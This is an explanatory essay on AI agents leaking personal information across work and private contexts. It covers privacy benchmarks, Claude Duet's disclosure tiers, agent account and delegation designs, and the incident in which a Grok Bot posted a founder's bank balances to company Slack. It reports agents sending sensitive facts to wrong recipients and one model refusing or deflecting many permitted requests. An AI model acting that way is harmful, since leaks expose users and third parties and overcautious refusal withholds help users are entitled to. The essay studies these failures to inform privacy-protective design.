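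No single default can suit both people who separate their work and private roles and people who mix them. A parent who separates them may not want her agent to mention the school play in a work thread about Halden. A parent who mixes them would be annoyed if her agent treated the play as private and therefore offered a customer that afternoon.

A woman who keeps one calendar for work and private life, because she likes to see all her commitments together, hasn't agreed to let her manager see them. An agent therefore needs separate settings for what it may combine when it talks to her and what it may tell other people. The first can follow her habits, but the second should start out restrictive, because she can always choose to share more later.

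### How researchers measure leaks

In a leakage test, researchers give a model a task, some facts that the recipient needs and others that the recipient shouldn't get. They then check what the model sends.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of whether agents leak private information. It expanded privacy norms into short stories, then into simulated records of an agent at work, and had the model take the last step, such as sending an email. GPT-4 leaked information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models were better at judging whether a disclosure was acceptable than at avoiding leaks in the messages they wrote. Both models are now old, but this gap is why later researchers test what agents do as well as what they say about privacy.

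*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested agents with whole tasks on simulated websites. It applied a standard of data minimisation, under which an agent may use sensitive information only if the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude were all prone to using sensitive information that the task didn't require.

Memory makes the problem harder because it stores facts from every part of someone's life together. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts on subjects from finance to mental health. Models wrote messages for these people to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor and a loan officer, with about 46 tasks per person. A fact that was necessary in one message could be inappropriate in another.

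Mireshghallah and colleagues used two measures. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that the model included. Violation@*n* considers only the facts about a person that at least one task requires the model to withhold. It is the share of those facts that reached at least one wrong recipient when the model wrote *n* drafts for each task. This worst-case measure grows quickly with *n*. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in each draft, the chance of revealing it at least once in *n* drafts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 5% risk per draft becomes about 23% over five drafts.

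GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty, or 25.1% with five drafts per task. The 9.6% figure is the better guide to a personal agent, which normally sends one version of each message, but such an agent will soon have done far more than forty tasks.

Many of the leaks were on a relevant subject but gave more detail than the recipient needed. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also others it didn't need. In some stranger examples from GPT-5 and the open model Qwen-3 32B, an emergency room received the size of a withheld bonus, and a human resources department received the case number of a divorce.

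*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use *CIMemories* for its main experiments because many of the remembered facts make sense only alongside others, and because much of the released data is unlabeled.

### The agents of 2026

Two newer benchmarks put current models to work in simulated applications. Neither involves an attacker. The agent leaks while trying to help.

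In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and three other apps. Twelve of the agents leaked information on more than half of the requests, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Skill at the task did not prevent leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information most often (96.6% of requests) but also leaked most often (98.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information on 81.2% of requests and leaked on 13.7%.

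That test gave each model the contents of the apps as text. When Goel and Gurevych had Opus 4.7 operate the apps on screen, it leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message. In one, the user had asked it to check her to-do list and send Nora a status update with whatever remained. It sent all twelve items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. A careful assistant would have left those out of a work update. But the user's wording invited the whole list, and some people would call this a badly phrased request more than a breach.

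Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, covered the newest models: 12 combinations of a model and a harness on 936 tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and WhatsApp. Every task came with a list of protected facts and of the people who mustn't receive them, which the agent never saw. A selection of the results:

| Harness and model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
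|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so leaks depend on the program around the model as well as on the model. None of these combinations of model and program is a consumer product like Duet or dots, which add their own protections.

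The percentages are a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues selected for hard cases in two ways. They reworded requests in ways that had produced leaks before, for instance by asking for a "complete" or "self-contained" message. Then they kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked. The comparison between agents is more reliable than the rates themselves. *Capable but Careless* has the same limitation, since its scenarios come from a search for requests that make agents leak.

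In one of the harder tasks, the reworded request came from a recruiting coordinator, who asked her agent to update a hiring manager on the candidates and keep to the wording of the source documents. GPT-6 Astra followed that instruction and, in doing so, passed on a note that one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The note was meant for the recruiting and compliance staff, while the manager was entitled to know each candidate's progress and qualifications.

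Leakage varied widely by type of information, which is the most useful result for someone who mixes work and home. Averaged over the 12 agents, credit-card details leaked 17.1% of the time, social security numbers 29.4%, booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. Models have evidently learned to treat a card number as sensitive wherever it appears. A hotel booking isn't sensitive in itself, and whether it may go to a colleague depends on the other parameters. Calendars had the highest average leakage of any source. This is a problem for the sales manager, because her diary lists her scan as an ordinary appointment, without the medical context that the clinic's letter provides.

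### Leaving out too much

An agent could avoid every leak by saying nothing, but it would then withhold information that people need. In the clinic example, if the message to her husband leaves out the school run, nobody collects their son. A test that counts only leaks would still give the agent a good score.

Goel and Gurevych's results for GPT-5.4 show the effect. It leaked on 18.8% of requests, not far above Opus 4.7, but refused or deflected 41.9%. They therefore also report leakage among the requests that an agent attempts, *L*/(1 − *R*), where *L* is the leakage rate and *R* the refusal rate. On this measure, GPT-5.4's rate rises to 32.4%, while the rate for Opus 4.7, which hardly ever refused, stays at 14.0%.

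*CIMemories* reports a milder version of the same trade-off. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate of the models tested, 14.8% over five drafts, but it also shared the smallest proportion of the necessary facts, 43.9%. Qwen-3 32B shared 57.6% of them and had a violation rate of 69.1%. Models that share similar proportions of the necessary facts can still differ widely in violations. GPT-5 shared 56.6%, almost as much as Qwen-3, with little more than a third of its violation rate.

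Studies have reached different results on whether better instructions help. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 prompts with increasingly strong warnings to share only what was necessary. Violations fell, but so did completeness, as if the model had simply become terser. Goel and Gurevych tried three prompts on three other models and found that violations fell while completeness rose. The prompt with the best task performance made the agent write down who the recipient was and what that person could appropriately learn before drafting a message. Leakage on attempted requests dropped from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages containing everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

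The difference in results probably comes partly from the models and the tests, not just from whether a prompt names the recipient or gives a plain warning. One of the successful prompts was a plain instruction to use only what the task needed. *CIMemories* gives the model some 147 facts in each prompt and counts one slip in any draft against it. Stating the recipient first still takes little effort, and it makes the agent consider the parameter that differs between the colleague and the husband.

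In the same study, filtering messages after they were drafted did much worse. A separate model with no information about the task removed sensitive items from the drafts. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing everything required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter removed items that were the point of the message. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a design in which the agent applies contextual integrity while it plans, before it acts.

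Training can make a model more or less likely to share personal information inappropriately. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had a violation rate of about 26% on *CIMemories* after 48 tasks, and a training method aimed at contextual integrity kept the rate under 5%. But according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to volunteer remembered details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* reports that models that follow a user's remembered preferences more faithfully also apply them more often in messages to third parties where they don't belong.

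### Claude Duet's tiers

Anthropic has combined several of these methods in Claude Duet. According to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Duet has a system prompt and a new classifier, both meant to stop it from leaking sensitive information. The classifier is a separate program that examines outgoing messages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* adds that the checks cover files and text that Duet uploads through its browser.

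The rules have two strict tiers:

- Never: login credentials, full payment card and bank account numbers, and government identification numbers. Duet has instructions not to share these even if the user asks.
- Only with explicit consent: other private information, including health and financial details. An instruction from the user to send the information can count as consent.

Duet may send information that falls under neither tier, subject to its general rules on approving messages. When the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit the new version for the user's approval. Unlike silent removal, this lets the user notice if something necessary is missing.

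In the clinic example, the user writes "I'll be at the clinic" to explain why the meeting has to move. She hasn't asked Duet to tell anyone, so under a strict reading of the consent rule, Duet should leave the clinic out of all three messages. If she writes "tell my manager it's a medical appointment", she consents to Duet sharing that fact with her manager only. Consent of this kind is what Nissenbaum calls a transmission principle, so the middle tier fits her theory fairly well.

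The top tier goes by type of information alone. An airline has a good reason to ask for a passport number, but Duet can't supply it. This is defensible as a safety margin, since a wrongly sent identity number can do lasting damage and the user can type it in herself. But if the pattern in *AgentCIScope* holds for Duet, the tier guards the kinds of information that models already protect best. The models there were worse at protecting bookings and preferences, and it's less clear that a classifier would recognise those as private. For example, a message telling a customer which hotel the user and her husband have booked for the weekend contains no health or financial detail.

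Anthropic acknowledges that during the research preview the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. Help Net Security's account gives no rate for either error. Users need both figures, because a classifier with few misses may still interrupt so often that people stop reading its warnings.

### Where individuals draw the line

Duet's tiers are the same for everyone. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much people differ. (This is a different Guo from the *AgentCIScope* author.) In August 2025 they recruited 169 US adults through the survey platform Prolific and showed each of them about ten of 60 scenarios.

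The scenarios came from *PrivacyLens*, and in each one someone breaks the usual norms by sharing information. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a friend who survived partner violence. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The least revealing version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing gave her name, the park where she jogs and the place where she attends meetings. Participants marked each version as acceptable or not.

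The researchers assigned each participant the role of sender, recipient or subject of the information. They told half of the groups that the sender was writing personally and the other half that the sender's AI agent would send the message automatically. This produced 1,650 personal boundaries, each made up of nine judgments.

For 13% of the boundaries, people rejected every version of the message, and for 15% they accepted every version. For the remaining 72%, they accepted some versions and rejected others. Messages were less acceptable when they included more detail or more identifying information.

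The role people played (sender, recipient or subject of the information) had no significant effect on how much they accepted overall, but it did change what they objected to. Recipients minded extra detail less than senders did when the senders were sharing their own information, and minded names less when the information was about a third person. Subjects had the most to lose but were no stricter about names than senders, contrary to what the team expected from earlier research.

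Delegation to AI had no significant overall effect either, but it made identification matter more. Among recipients of a message about the sender, acceptance of versions that named the person was 28 to 30 percentage points lower when an AI agent sent it. When the message was about someone else, acceptance of named versions was 13 to 15 points lower, while detailed versions that named nobody were about 15 points more acceptable. Among senders sharing their own information, acceptance of named versions was about 24 points lower, unless the message was very detailed. These breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main finding about identification.

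This suggests that, for an agent, leaving out a name matters more than trimming a detail. It also means an agent can't simply copy the way its user writes, because she may be happy to name her son's teacher in her own messages but feel differently about software doing it for her.

The low level of agreement is the most awkward result for designers. Two people who judged the same scenario, in the same role and with the same kind of sender, agreed on an average of 59% of the nine versions, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. The same person's boundaries in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time, so past choices are also a poor guide to a person's future choices. Neither age nor attitude to AI helped predict how much people would accept.

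This finding supports only limited conclusions, because the participants judged invented messages with nothing at stake, and the study used scenarios chosen to break norms, where opinions are likely to split. People would surely agree more about routine cases, such as whether to tell a dentist about a toothache.

### When shared norms run out

These results support an old objection to contextual integrity. Under the theory, an agent should follow the norms of the context, but in a particular case there may be no norm that everyone accepts. A human annotator who checked *AgentCIScope* disagreed with some of its labels in such cases. The annotator thought that hotel staff could reasonably learn a guest's preferences, because this lets them give better service, and that a scholarship committee might properly see detailed academic records.

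The benchmarks mostly avoid cases on which people disagree. In both *CIMemories* and *AgentCIScope*, a language model judged each fact from the viewpoint of three personas, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. In a typical *CIMemories* task, this leaves about 56 of a person's 147 facts (38%) without a label, so even a perfect score covers only the clear cases. Goel and Gurevych caution that their labels may not suit other cultures or organisations.

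One reply is that the clear cases matter most for now. The annotator agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels in the sample, and no reasonable view of privacy would allow an agent to send a divorce case number to human resources. Agents still get clear cases wrong, so developers have plenty to fix before philosophical disagreement becomes the main obstacle. That is the right order of priorities, but it doesn't resolve the case of the husband and the scan.

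Defenders of the theory can also point out that it already allows for individual choice. In many contexts the norm is that the subject decides, so the agent has to find out what she wants. A stored profile isn't enough, because people's choices in one scenario reveal little about their choices in the next. Guo, Xu and colleagues warn against deciding from a profile, past sharing or passive observation alone. The agent can instead ask about the case in hand, with a question such as "Does your husband know about the scan?" Only she can answer this, and doing so takes a few seconds.

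The agent often doesn't need to ask the user. For 87% of the boundaries in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, people accepted at least one of the nine versions, even though every scenario breached the usual norms. People who disagree about sharing the full story may all accept a vaguer one. "She can't make Wednesday" suits a user however much she tells her colleagues. A vaguer version doesn't work when the recipient needs the detail, as an insurer or a doctor does, so the agent then has to ask or rely on an explicit instruction.

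None of these replies deals fully with information about other people. Suppose a colleague has told the sales manager in confidence that he is getting divorced, and she asks her agent to brief her manager on why the colleague's accounts are slipping. Her instruction might satisfy Duet's consent rule, which depends on what the user wants. But the divorce is the colleague's to disclose, and the agent can't ask him without revealing that it knows. Guo, Xu and colleagues argue that users shouldn't be the sole authority in such cases, but leave open how an agent should weigh one person's boundary against another's. The agent can at least draft the briefing without the divorce and tell the sales manager what it left out and why.

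## How accounts, memory and shared computers keep contexts apart

Leaving a colleague's divorce out of a briefing depends on the agent's judgement. A user can also try to separate two parts of her life by giving each its own agent. Shane Mac did this, and in October 2026 one of his agents posted his bank balances to his company's Slack anyway.

Mac runs the start-up XMTP Labs and had used Grok Bot since August. According to Mint, he had two Bots. He gave "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts and linked "Chief of Staff" to his work Slack. The Austrian newspaper Heute adds that "Personal CFO" had a standing task to summarise his accounts every month and send the summary only to him.

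The summary went to a company channel instead, under Mac's name. It listed his checking and savings balances, construction costs for a house, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. According to Heute, other executives could read it for about two hours. Mac found out when an employee alerted him. "I thought I had things set up as separate, personal and work," he told the reporter.

The two accounts disagree about how the summary got there:

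| | Mint | Heute |
|---|---|---|
| Which Bot posted it | Personal CFO | Chief of Staff, after a message from Personal CFO |
| Why it chose that channel | It confused chat groups with similar names | A report from a "CFO" seemed to belong in the executives' channel |
| Whether anyone asked for it | Mac had given an ambiguous instruction | Nobody had |

Both accounts may be partly right. In a follow-up post, Mac blamed an ambiguous instruction, while his remark that nobody had asked for the message probably came from his first reaction. If the instruction was the standing monthly one, nobody asked for a post that day, but the Bot was still following an order. The confusion over names could also have happened after one Bot passed the report to the other. This is guesswork, because neither account includes the wording of the instruction or a log of the steps.

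Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, points to a third factor, the cloud computer that the Bots shared. Chief of Staff might have found the report there without receiving a message. The size of the audience is uncertain too. Heute, citing the German technology magazine t3n, describes an executive channel, but t3n's *Kontostand und Ausgaben gepostet* (2026) calls it public. It could have been both, because any member of a Slack workspace can open a public channel, even one named for executives.

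The finance Bot may have had access to Slack, although Heute reports that it didn't. According to Cursor's documentation, a connected app is available to all of a user's Bots, so the finance Bot would have had access unless Mac had linked Slack in some other way.

Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but the press accounts don't explain what the team changed. It may have only improved how Bots tell similar chat names apart. Mac switched off all his personal connectors for the time being.

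Read-only access did not prevent the leak. Grok Bot's finance integration, which launched on 26 September, connects to accounts through the data service Plaid and never receives the user's bank credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026). This setup keeps an agent from moving money but doesn't limit where it may send what it has read.

Most of what we know about this incident comes from Mac. PYMNTS cites a Bloomberg report that Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, so we can't infer much from one public incident about how often this happens. But Mac's setup was an obvious choice, and the documentation shows why it was weaker than it looked.

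### One computer for every Bot

SpaceXAI says in its security guide that every Bot can access the files, browser sessions and command-line credentials on the shared cloud computer, and it tells users not to rely on separate Bots as a security boundary.

A shared computer can carry information from one context to another through files, browser logins and command-line credentials. If a home Bot downloads a bank statement, a work Bot can open the file. If the home Bot signs in to a school's website, the work Bot can visit the site without entering a password. Command-line credentials are saved keys that let programs log in to a service, and any Bot that can run those programs can use them.

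Bots need permission to run commands on a user's own laptop, but that permission applies to all the user's Bots. A user who chooses "Always allow" for a Bot that sorts her family photos gives the same access to the Bot that handles her customers.

A Bot's name and instructions therefore describe its job but don't limit what it can access. A Bot told to deal only with household money will still probably leave customer files alone most of the time. But this separation fails when the model misreads an instruction, which is when the user needs it most.

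SpaceXAI's own marketing makes this easy to misunderstand. Its launch post described employees who run several Bots, with a "chief of staff" on top and a specialist for each kind of work. Mac's names for his Bots follow much the same pattern. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) places five Team Bots on the company's organisation chart, each with a "carefully scoped responsibility" such as billing or collections. A company's chart suggests that the billing clerk can't open the chief executive's personal bank account. Sharing matters less for accounting Bots that all serve one employer, but a private user who copies the pattern at home may expect a separation between Bots that doesn't exist.

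Cybernews ran Ancell's article with the comment that Mac should have read the fine print. The warning was in the security guide, but few people study such a guide before connecting a bank account. A product that presents its Bots as separate workers should show users what the Bots share as they connect the account.

Someone who wants real separation between contexts in Grok Bot has to control which logins and files are on the computer. She can sign out of services and delete sensitive files after use, but she has to remember to do this every time. A second user account is more dependable. SpaceXAI assigns the computer to the user account, so a second account should come with its own computer, though she would need another subscription and another set of connections.

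### Whose account the agent uses

The shared computer is one way for information to cross contexts. The accounts behind the connectors are another, and here products follow three main designs:

- The agent acts through the user's accounts and can see what she can see.
- The agent has accounts of its own, with permissions that someone chooses for it.
- The agent has a separate identity in each channel, with its own accounts and memory there.

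Slackbot follows the first design. This works well between colleagues because, according to Slack, nobody can use it to read a private channel or direct message they aren't part of. But an agent that acts as the user doesn't separate the parts of her own life.

An agent with its own account starts with no access, and someone has to decide what to grant it. A bookkeeping agent might get a mailbox for invoices and read access to one bank account. It can't leak the clinic's letter, because the letter never reaches a place the agent can search. But everyone who instructs the agent can use its permissions, which may exceed their own.

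### How Claude Tag divides a workspace

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for shared Slack channels, has its own accounts and separate identities. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains why the company gave up on having the agent act as the user. Agents now schedule tasks for themselves and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. A shared agent also takes instructions from several people at once, and no single person's permissions would be right every time.

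In a channel, Claude acts under its own name. It posts as the Claude app, proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and searches the company's database through a service account, which an administrator creates for software rather than for a person. Claude doesn't use anyone's personal login, so Anthropic promises that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents".

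Administrators set a baseline of connections and skills that every channel in the workspace inherits, and they can override it for a particular channel. For instance, they might give the engineering channel access to GitHub, or confine the customer database to one private sales channel. Permissions for the same service can also differ between channels. Claude might have read-only access to the data warehouse in a general channel but also be able to write to it in the data team's private channel.

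Inheriting settings from the baseline saves work, but if an administrator adds the shared drive to the baseline to help one team, every channel that hasn't overridden the setting also gets access to the drive.

Claude has a separate identity in each private channel, so in the legal channel it can't read code unless someone has given it access there. Anthropic applies the same boundary to memory, so what Claude learns in a private channel doesn't appear in the rest of the workspace. Public channels share one identity across the workspace, so something Claude learns in one can presumably come up in another. This is reasonable because any employee could have read it in the original channel.

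Direct messages, by contrast, run on the employee's own claude.ai account, use her connectors and put her name on the result. Anthropic recommends them for email drafts and for tools that should never be in a channel. This keeps personal accounts out of shared conversations, but it brings back the problem of the agent acting as the user. If she has connected both her bank and Slack to that account, a single agent can again read her balance and post to her colleagues. Anthropic's separation of channels from direct messages would have helped Mac only if he had kept those two connectors in different accounts.

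The main drawback of the channel design is that people can reach data they couldn't open themselves. Anthropic says that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile allows it. An agent that acts as the user can reach what that user may open, while Claude Tag in a channel can reach what the channel's profile permits, whoever asks. Anthropic plans an additional check for organisations with complex clearance rules, which would limit Claude to data that both the person and the channel may use.

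Suppose the sales manager's private channel for the Halden account has access to the company's margins, which she is allowed to see but a junior colleague in the channel is not. At present, he can get them by asking Claude. The planned check would limit who can request information, so Claude would answer her and refuse him. But if she asked in the channel, he could still read the answer.

Until then, deciding who joins a channel also means deciding who can use its data. Anthropic suggests that administrators limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member is allowed to see, and on Enterprise plans they can restrict who may use Claude at all. But the company also advises generous access, reporting from its own experience that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it from the start, because Claude can then combine a Slack thread with a document and a database query.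 This is a company's account of its own product, though it is plausible. Generous access makes sense for low-risk material such as public project notes. For margins, salaries or anything about a named person's health, the least-privileged-member rule is better, even if Claude then can't answer some questions.

Two technical measures reinforce the boundary. A separate layer adds Claude's credentials to each outgoing network request and blocks traffic to any host that an administrator hasn't allowed. Connected systems also record Claude's actions under its own accounts, so an investigator can tell them apart from an employee's.

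### OpenAI's choice between two kinds of account

OpenAI leaves more of this to the people who build an agent. Its workspace agents are shared by a team for repeated tasks, and the builder chooses a login type for each connected app. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an "end-user account" has each person who runs the agent log in as themselves, while an "agent-owned account" is a shared connection that everyone uses.

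According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), every app that the agent uses in Slack needs a shared connection, because Slack can't pause a task to let each person log in. The same agent can therefore work with each colleague's own permissions in ChatGPT but with one shared set in Slack.

The shared connection can be a builder's personal account, unlike in a Claude Tag channel. Suppose the sales manager builds an agent to answer questions about contract renewals, connects it to her own Gmail, where the contracts are, and adds it to the team's Slack channel. A colleague who asks it about "Wednesday" might learn about her scan. OpenAI repeatedly warns about this on its help page and advises builders to use a service account limited to what the agent needs. In this case, that could be a mailbox used only for renewals.

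Builders can also constrain a connector, for example by letting an agent email only addresses at one company's domain or read only one document. These constraints limit what the agent can request but don't filter what the connector returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return an email that contains it. Limiting an agent to one mailbox is therefore much safer than giving it a full mailbox and banning certain searches.

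As of April 2026, OpenAI also keeps these agents' memory separate. Each user has their own memory for tasks in ChatGPT, each Slack channel has its own, and nothing passes between the two. This prevents a fact from a private ChatGPT session from reaching a channel through memory, but the agent could still find that fact in the shared mailbox if it is there.

### Why authority should shrink when an agent passes it on

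So far, these designs control what one agent can access. In Heute's version of the Mac case, each Bot stayed within its own permissions. The leak came from combining the finance Bot's ability to read the bank data with the other Bot's ability to post to Slack.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper by researchers at Huawei, proposes a way to limit what happens when agents hand work to each other. It treats delegation like a contract, with terms that the system checks each time an agent acts. The paper contrasts this with OAuth, the common standard behind the consent screen where a user gives an app access to her Gmail. OAuth gives the app a token with fixed permissions that can't adapt if circumstances change. Handing part of the job to a second agent requires further tokens nested inside the first.

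A grant can limit an agent's authority by scope, conditions and depth. Scope sets which resources the agent may use, such as proposals but not budgets when it edits files. Conditions set when the grant is valid, for example only for ten seconds, or only while the employee is on the company's network. Depth sets how many times the authority can pass from one agent to another. At a depth of one, the sales manager's agent could pass its authority to a helper, but the helper couldn't pass it on.

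Ibrahim and Li write an ordinary permission check as

Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) ⇔ *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*),

where *u* is whoever wants access, *o* is an object such as a document, and *ℓ* is a relation such as "owner" or "viewer". The system looks up who has that relation to the object and checks whether *u* is among them. For an agent, they want it to check the agent's own identity as well as the authority that the agent has received through delegation.

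If *S*₀ is the scope that the user grants and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the scopes that each agent passes to the next, the rule is that

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

Each agent can pass on all or part of the authority it received, but never more. Security researchers call this attenuation. An agent should usually pass on less than it received, because a helper normally does only part of the job. If the sales manager's agent asks a helper to find a hotel near Halden's office, the helper needs the dates and the address, but not access to her inbox. The helper can then do less damage if it makes a mistake, and expose less data if it follows a malicious instruction on a hotel's website.

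Without this rule, an agent could also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. For example, a finance Bot with no permission to post in Slack could pass its report to a Bot that can post there.

But narrowing scopes might not have stopped the leak from Mac's account. Mac had separately given Chief of Staff permission to post in Slack, so it didn't need permission from Personal CFO. Access rules control who can open the bank account, but they don't cover text that has already left it. To block the post, the system would have had to attach a limit to the report itself, such as "for Mac only", and apply it to every Bot that received the report. A ban on passing bank data to other Bots would also have worked in Heute's version, but not if Chief of Staff found the file on the shared computer.

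The evidence for the framework consists of mathematical proofs and speed tests on large artificial permission systems. It shows that a computer can enforce such rules, but not whether ordinary users could write them. Few people would fill in conditions and depth limits before asking an agent to find a hotel, so providers would have to supply sensible defaults. Overly tight defaults could stop an agent from doing what its user wants. For example, an agent whose permission expires at six could not book a late train at half past six.

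### What remains after a connector is gone

Removing a connector stops the agent from fetching new data. Data it has already fetched may remain in its memory, the conversation, files on its computer and messages it has sent. When Mac switched off his connectors, the agent could no longer read his accounts, but his colleagues had already seen the balances.

Disconnecting an app from Claude Duet ends new access but doesn't erase what Duet has kept in memory, as Help Net Security reports. To remove that, the user has to delete the history or reset the memory. Deleting the account removes everything stored. Apps that someone has connected to Anthropic's Claude also carry over to Duet, so someone who linked her work calendar to Claude months ago may find that her new personal agent can read it too.

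After a user disconnects a bank account from ChatGPT, OpenAI has up to 30 days to delete the data from its systems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Wants ChatGPT To Access Your Bank Accounts* (2026). Users can also view and delete "financial memories", such as goals or debts the chatbot has saved. If they have allowed OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models, financial details in those chats may become training data, and deleting a memory afterwards doesn't undo the training.

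Deleting a Bot in Grok Bot leaves its files and browser sessions on the shared computer, according to SpaceXAI. A user who deletes her "Personal CFO" Bot may therefore leave her bank's website signed in for her remaining Bots. SpaceXAI recommends that she stop the related routines, sign out of websites, uninstall the connector, revoke its permission in the source service, and delete the files before she removes the Bot. Revoking the permission matters because uninstalling a connector doesn't always cancel the consent recorded by the source service.

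Summaries are the hardest thing to clean up. After reading a bank statement, an agent might save the note "money is tight until March". The note contains no account number or amount, so someone searching the memory for bank data could easily miss it. Tests of agents with memory have found this kind of detail in messages to the wrong people. Information can also pass from work into private life. After an employee leaves her job and disconnects the company's mail, her personal agent may still have notes on which of the company's customers were unhappy.

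If providers stored the source of each memory, removing a connector could bring up a list of everything the agent had learned through it, with an option to delete it all. Memories that combine several sources, such as a conclusion drawn from a bank statement and an email, would be harder to handle, but showing them to the user would be better than keeping them silently.

### A job, a side business and a family

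Suppose the sales manager also restores furniture and sells it online at weekends. She could connect everything to one agent or use a different design for each part of her life.

At work, she uses Claude Tag in the private Halden channel, where it can read the customer database and the current price list. She uses direct messages for her own drafts, on a Claude account with no personal connectors. The furniture business has a bank account and a mailbox for orders, and its agent signs in only to those, under a user account she uses for nothing else. At home, another agent uses her private email and the family calendar.

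She doesn't connect the agent to the joint account she shares with her husband or to their son's savings account, which is in her name. Rosanna Bellini, quoted in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, warns that linking joint or custodial accounts can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. If she wants help with the household budget, she should ask her husband before she connects the joint account.

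| Design | What it blocks | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything, acting as her | Others' private files that she couldn't open herself | Keeping her own contexts apart, because every message depends on the agent's judgement |
| Home agent, acting as her | Work and furniture data, because she hasn't connected them | Planning a week that includes all three |
| Furniture agent, with its own accounts | Her private mail and the joint account | Finding an order that a customer sent to her private address |
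| Claude in the Halden channel | Other channels' private memory and everyone's personal accounts | Answering questions that need data from outside the channel; limiting what individual members can ask for |

Her clinic scan clashes with Wednesday's sales review. The home agent has the details of the scan, and the work agent has those of the review. Since the work agent has never had access to the clinic's letter, it can't mention the letter to a colleague, even if it misjudges what colleagues should hear. She has to tell the work agent herself that she can't make two o'clock, but she can do that in one sentence and decide what to include.

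Keeping the furniture business separate is more of a nuisance. In November she wants to know whether she can afford a load of oak. The furniture agent can see the business account but not the household savings she would use to cover a shortfall. She can check the savings herself and tell the agent how much she is willing to spend, without revealing how much the family has. A single agent would have answered immediately, but it would also have had access to the family's savings information when it wrote to the timber merchant.

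She could also mix the two contexts by accident, for example by forwarding a furniture order to her work address or connecting her work calendar to the home agent to save time. The more inconvenient the separation is, the more often she will be tempted to take such shortcuts. She therefore needs a few deliberate links between the contexts, each carrying as little information as possible.

A shared calendar that shows only busy times works well because it lets a person's work and private agents avoid double bookings without learning what each other's appointments are. If a customer asks her for a meeting at four on Thursday, her work agent can see that she isn't free, but not that she has promised that hour to her son's teacher. It therefore has to ask her which of the two can move.

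## Messages to family, friends and colleagues

If the sales manager gives her Thursday hour to the customer, someone has to ask her son's teacher for another time. Her home agent can help in four ways. It can draft a message for her to send. It can send one from her account, in her name. It can write to the teacher openly as her agent. Or it can handle the whole exchange, offering times and answering questions until the meeting is in the calendar.

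### What the teacher believes

When the agent only drafts the message and the boy's mother sends it, the teacher believes that it came from her. This is close enough to the truth if she read it and meant it, but she may only skim it. A fluent draft might offer "any afternoon next week", and once she presses send, she has made that offer. People seem willing to put their names to such text. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

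If the agent sends the message without showing it to the mother, the teacher wrongly assumes that the mother has seen it. When the teacher mentions it at the school gate, the mother may not know what she means. The teacher also has no reason to suspect software, so any rudeness or mistake looks like the mother's own.

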